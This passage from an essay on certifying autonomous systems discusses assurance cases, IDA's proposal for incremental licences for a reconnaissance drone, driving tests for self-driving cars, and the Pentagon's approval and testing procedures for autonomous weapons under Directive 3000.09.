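The last defeater is the most serious. With the detector switched off, the monitor was tested on ordinary obstacles, but in service it will have to handle the ones the detector misses. If both have trouble with thin wires, the monitor might fail on one in ten of the obstacles the detector misses. The chance of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Testers need to collect obstacles that the detector misses and try the monitor on them. The same problem limits a concession in the guidebook, where the Department accepts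 weaker evidence about a system that has a validated run-time monitor.

An assurance case makes such assumptions visible, but there is no agreed rule for combining the evidence. The calculation wrongly treats 299 simulated encounters as equal to 299 real ones. The proof contributes no probability, although its assumptions could be wrong. The Department lists the difficulty of assessing overall confidence among the method's limitations. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues applied to driverless cars, can combine earlier evidence with miles driven, but somebody still has to choose a figure for the strength of the earlier evidence.

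Another objection is confirmation bias. The people who write an assurance case usually want approval for their system, so they tend to look for evidence that supports the claim. A reviewer may also fail to ask what is missing from a well-ordered argument. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway, which had undermined its safety case.

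Listing defeaters helps only if someone tries hard to find them. In the example, a developer who never thought of thin wires would have presented a tidy case for a drone ten times too dangerous. An independent team told to refute the case would be more likely to find the problem. Starting early also helps. Tate's briefing cites an SAE standard under which developers should build the case as they make design decisions, rather than afterward to justify a finished product.

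### Permission that widens and narrows

In 2016 IDA proposed using such arguments to license autonomous systems. An authority would permit a system to carry out specified missions in specified surroundings and under a specified plan of operation. As with a driver's licence, the permission would require enough assurance for the purpose, but not proof beyond all doubt.

IDA's main example is a reconnaissance drone that plans its own routes. High winds push it off course and make it misjudge its speed, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and power lines. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat terrain. Later licences would allow either stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both, and a general licence would come last. Holding both intermediate licences would not justify a general one, because however much the drone flies under them, it is never tested in a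 strong gust near an obstacle.

Testers would judge the drone's behaviour using what IDA calls normative oracles. Each is a test oracle with three parts, which IDA compares to an answer key, a grader and a score. An oracle doesn't have to specify the best action in advance. Choosing a good path through rough terrain is difficult, but anyone can tell afterwards that getting stuck was a bad result.

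Engineers can sometimes build an oracle into the system, so that it detects and corrects its own errors. IDA warns that they then need a new oracle to check the correction. On the Boeing 787, engineers built a check for misaligned data packets into the software that handled the transponder's signals, but did not monitor that software's performance during tests. They therefore did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

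The armed forces could start using a system as soon as its limited licence made it useful, and its service record would count towards a wider licence. However, even thousands of safe flights in light wind are little evidence of how a system would perform in strong wind. Every extension therefore needs some evidence from outside the current licence, such as test flights, simulation, or the silent decisions that Porter and colleagues suggested recording.

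A system could also lose its licence for some tasks. Developers who change the design may invalidate the arguments behind the licence and have to make them again. Systems that learn would need new tests at regular intervals, or whenever a monitor found a growing mismatch between their decisions and the standard. In an example from the Department's guidebook, a vehicle that has got stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, a change testers could barely notice. It might keep its licence for green fields but lose the one for ploughed land. IDA suggests that operators could then restore the software to the state in which it first entered service.

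The 2025 guidebook includes a similar method called task-based certification. Testers certify a system for particular tasks, add more as it improves, and withhold certificates for tasks it has not shown it can perform reliably. The Department also compares this to the way people gain qualifications during training. The guidebook gives less detail than IDA's plan and has no procedure for withdrawing a certificate after a change. It does not recommend task-based certification for black boxes or test adequacy. This is consistent, because a certificate limits what a system may do but adds no evidence about how well it does it.

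IDA acknowledged that even for safety, the most advanced area, it had found few concrete methods for building the arguments, combining licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system, or designing efficient tests. In 2025 the Department listed the difficulty of assessing overall confidence, which is part of the same gap.

### What a driving test takes for granted

Researchers who work on cars have also taken up the idea. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, argue that familiar routines such as driving exams may build trust in autonomous systems better than technical checklists. Their claim is about public trust, and a routine can build trust without measuring safety well.

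The Technical University of Munich has tried a symbolic version of licensing. TUM's *The ultimate challenge for autonomous driving* invited developers to take automated cars along country roads, motorways and busy city streets at a 2025 trade fair. Successful entrants would receive an "Autonomous Driver Licence" at a publicity ceremony. The university also offered entrants comprehensive data on the entire route. Developers could tune a learned component to that one route, whereas a human learner who practises a test route still acquires skills that work on other streets.

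Germany's official procedure is closer to IDA's plan. According to All About Industries, a driverless vehicle first needs a technical inspection and type approval, and then the authorities must approve the specific area where it will operate. Independent experts assess the vehicle partly through test drives in real traffic.

A driving exam works for people because examiners already know a great deal about the candidate. According to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, most licensing tests check vision, knowledge of the rules, and the physical skills of driving. Examiners don't check whether the candidate understands that a person who walks behind a van still exists, or that a pedestrian pushing a bicycle is still a pedestrian. The Uber and Cruise crashes both involved gaps in this kind of understanding.

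The exam itself is weak statistical evidence. Ten miles without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that a driver crashes less often than about once every three miles. Human drivers average one reported crash in roughly 500,000 miles. Examiners can rely on a short test because millions of earlier candidates passed similar ones and then drove for years, which shows roughly how safe such people are. A new driverless car belongs to no group with a record like that, and after a software update, its own record may no longer apply.

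A teenager who drives in good weather gains some skill that helps in the rain. Fortune (2015) reported an argument that driverless cars do not gain skill this way and would need a software upgrade to handle worse conditions, though it added that machine learning might change that. IDA's practice of licensing each set of conditions separately avoids assuming that a system that performs well in one set will perform well in another.

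In other ways, machines are easier to examine than people. Testers can repeat a machine's exam thousands of times in simulation, stage emergencies too dangerous for a learner, and read some of the machine's internal states. A machine's exam should therefore be much longer than a person's and test the abilities that examiners take for granted in people. Henry Liu, one of the Michigan researchers who proposed a test of basic driving competence, told Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent all crashes involving self-driving vehicles. A basic test can still help reject cars that are plainly not ready.

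### Weapons and the offices that approve them

The Pentagon already has something like a licensing procedure for autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. According to the Department's guidebook, the directive requires senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second.

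The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic developmental and operational tests, and an analysis of unexpected emergent behaviour. After a software change, testers must check with the best available methods that critical safety features still work. They must also look for new operating states, in which the weapon can behave differently. A large change may require a new operational test of the whole system. The directive doesn't set an acceptable rate of mistaken attacks or specify how much evidence is enough, so the officials who sign the approval have to decide both.

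The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, does much of the independent checking. *Operational Testing and Autonomy* (Holcomb, 2016) explains that Congress created the office in 1983 and that its director reports directly to both the defence secretary and Congress. The armed services run their own operational tests, but the office decides whether their plans are adequate and analyses the data independently. The tests must include a live opposing force trying to win. Under the directive, the office also oversees the development of test standards for autonomous weapons and decides when new operating states need further tests.

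In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, citing a review that had found redundant work. The order could not change the office's legal duties, but it left far fewer people to carry them out. The cut is especially likely to affect testing of autonomous weapons, because developers update their software often and each update may need a new decision about testing. With fewer analysts, the office has to examine fewer updates, take longer over them, or rely more on the services whose weapons it is supposed to check.

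Two months earlier, CNAS had recommended that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to test, so that testers would not face "hidden AI". It also recommended that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools, turn broad principles such as "equitability" into measurable quantities, and keep testers and operators involved in choosing performance measures. These steps would make evidence easier to compare across programmes, but they would not determine how much evidence a weapon needs.

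CNAS also advised the Pentagon to identify such systems by the features that make them hard to test, instead of by a general definition of AI or by what developers report. Tate's 2019 briefing had suggested much the same, listing a huge state space, abrupt responses to small changes, hidden reasoning, behaviour that changes over time, and emergent behaviour. Identifying systems this way would help with test planning, but the directive's reviews still depend on whether a weapon counts as autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing disagreement about the term and argues for updating the existing definitions.

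The organisations that buy and operate these systems are also changing. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a new post to manage uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, reporting directly to the Pentagon's leadership. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that Hegseth proposed the command in early October and that an internal memo two months later set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan. A body that buys or operates autonomous weapons would know their tasks well, but it would also want them in service. If it also issued the licences, it would need outside reviewers with access to the test data and the power to refuse a licence.
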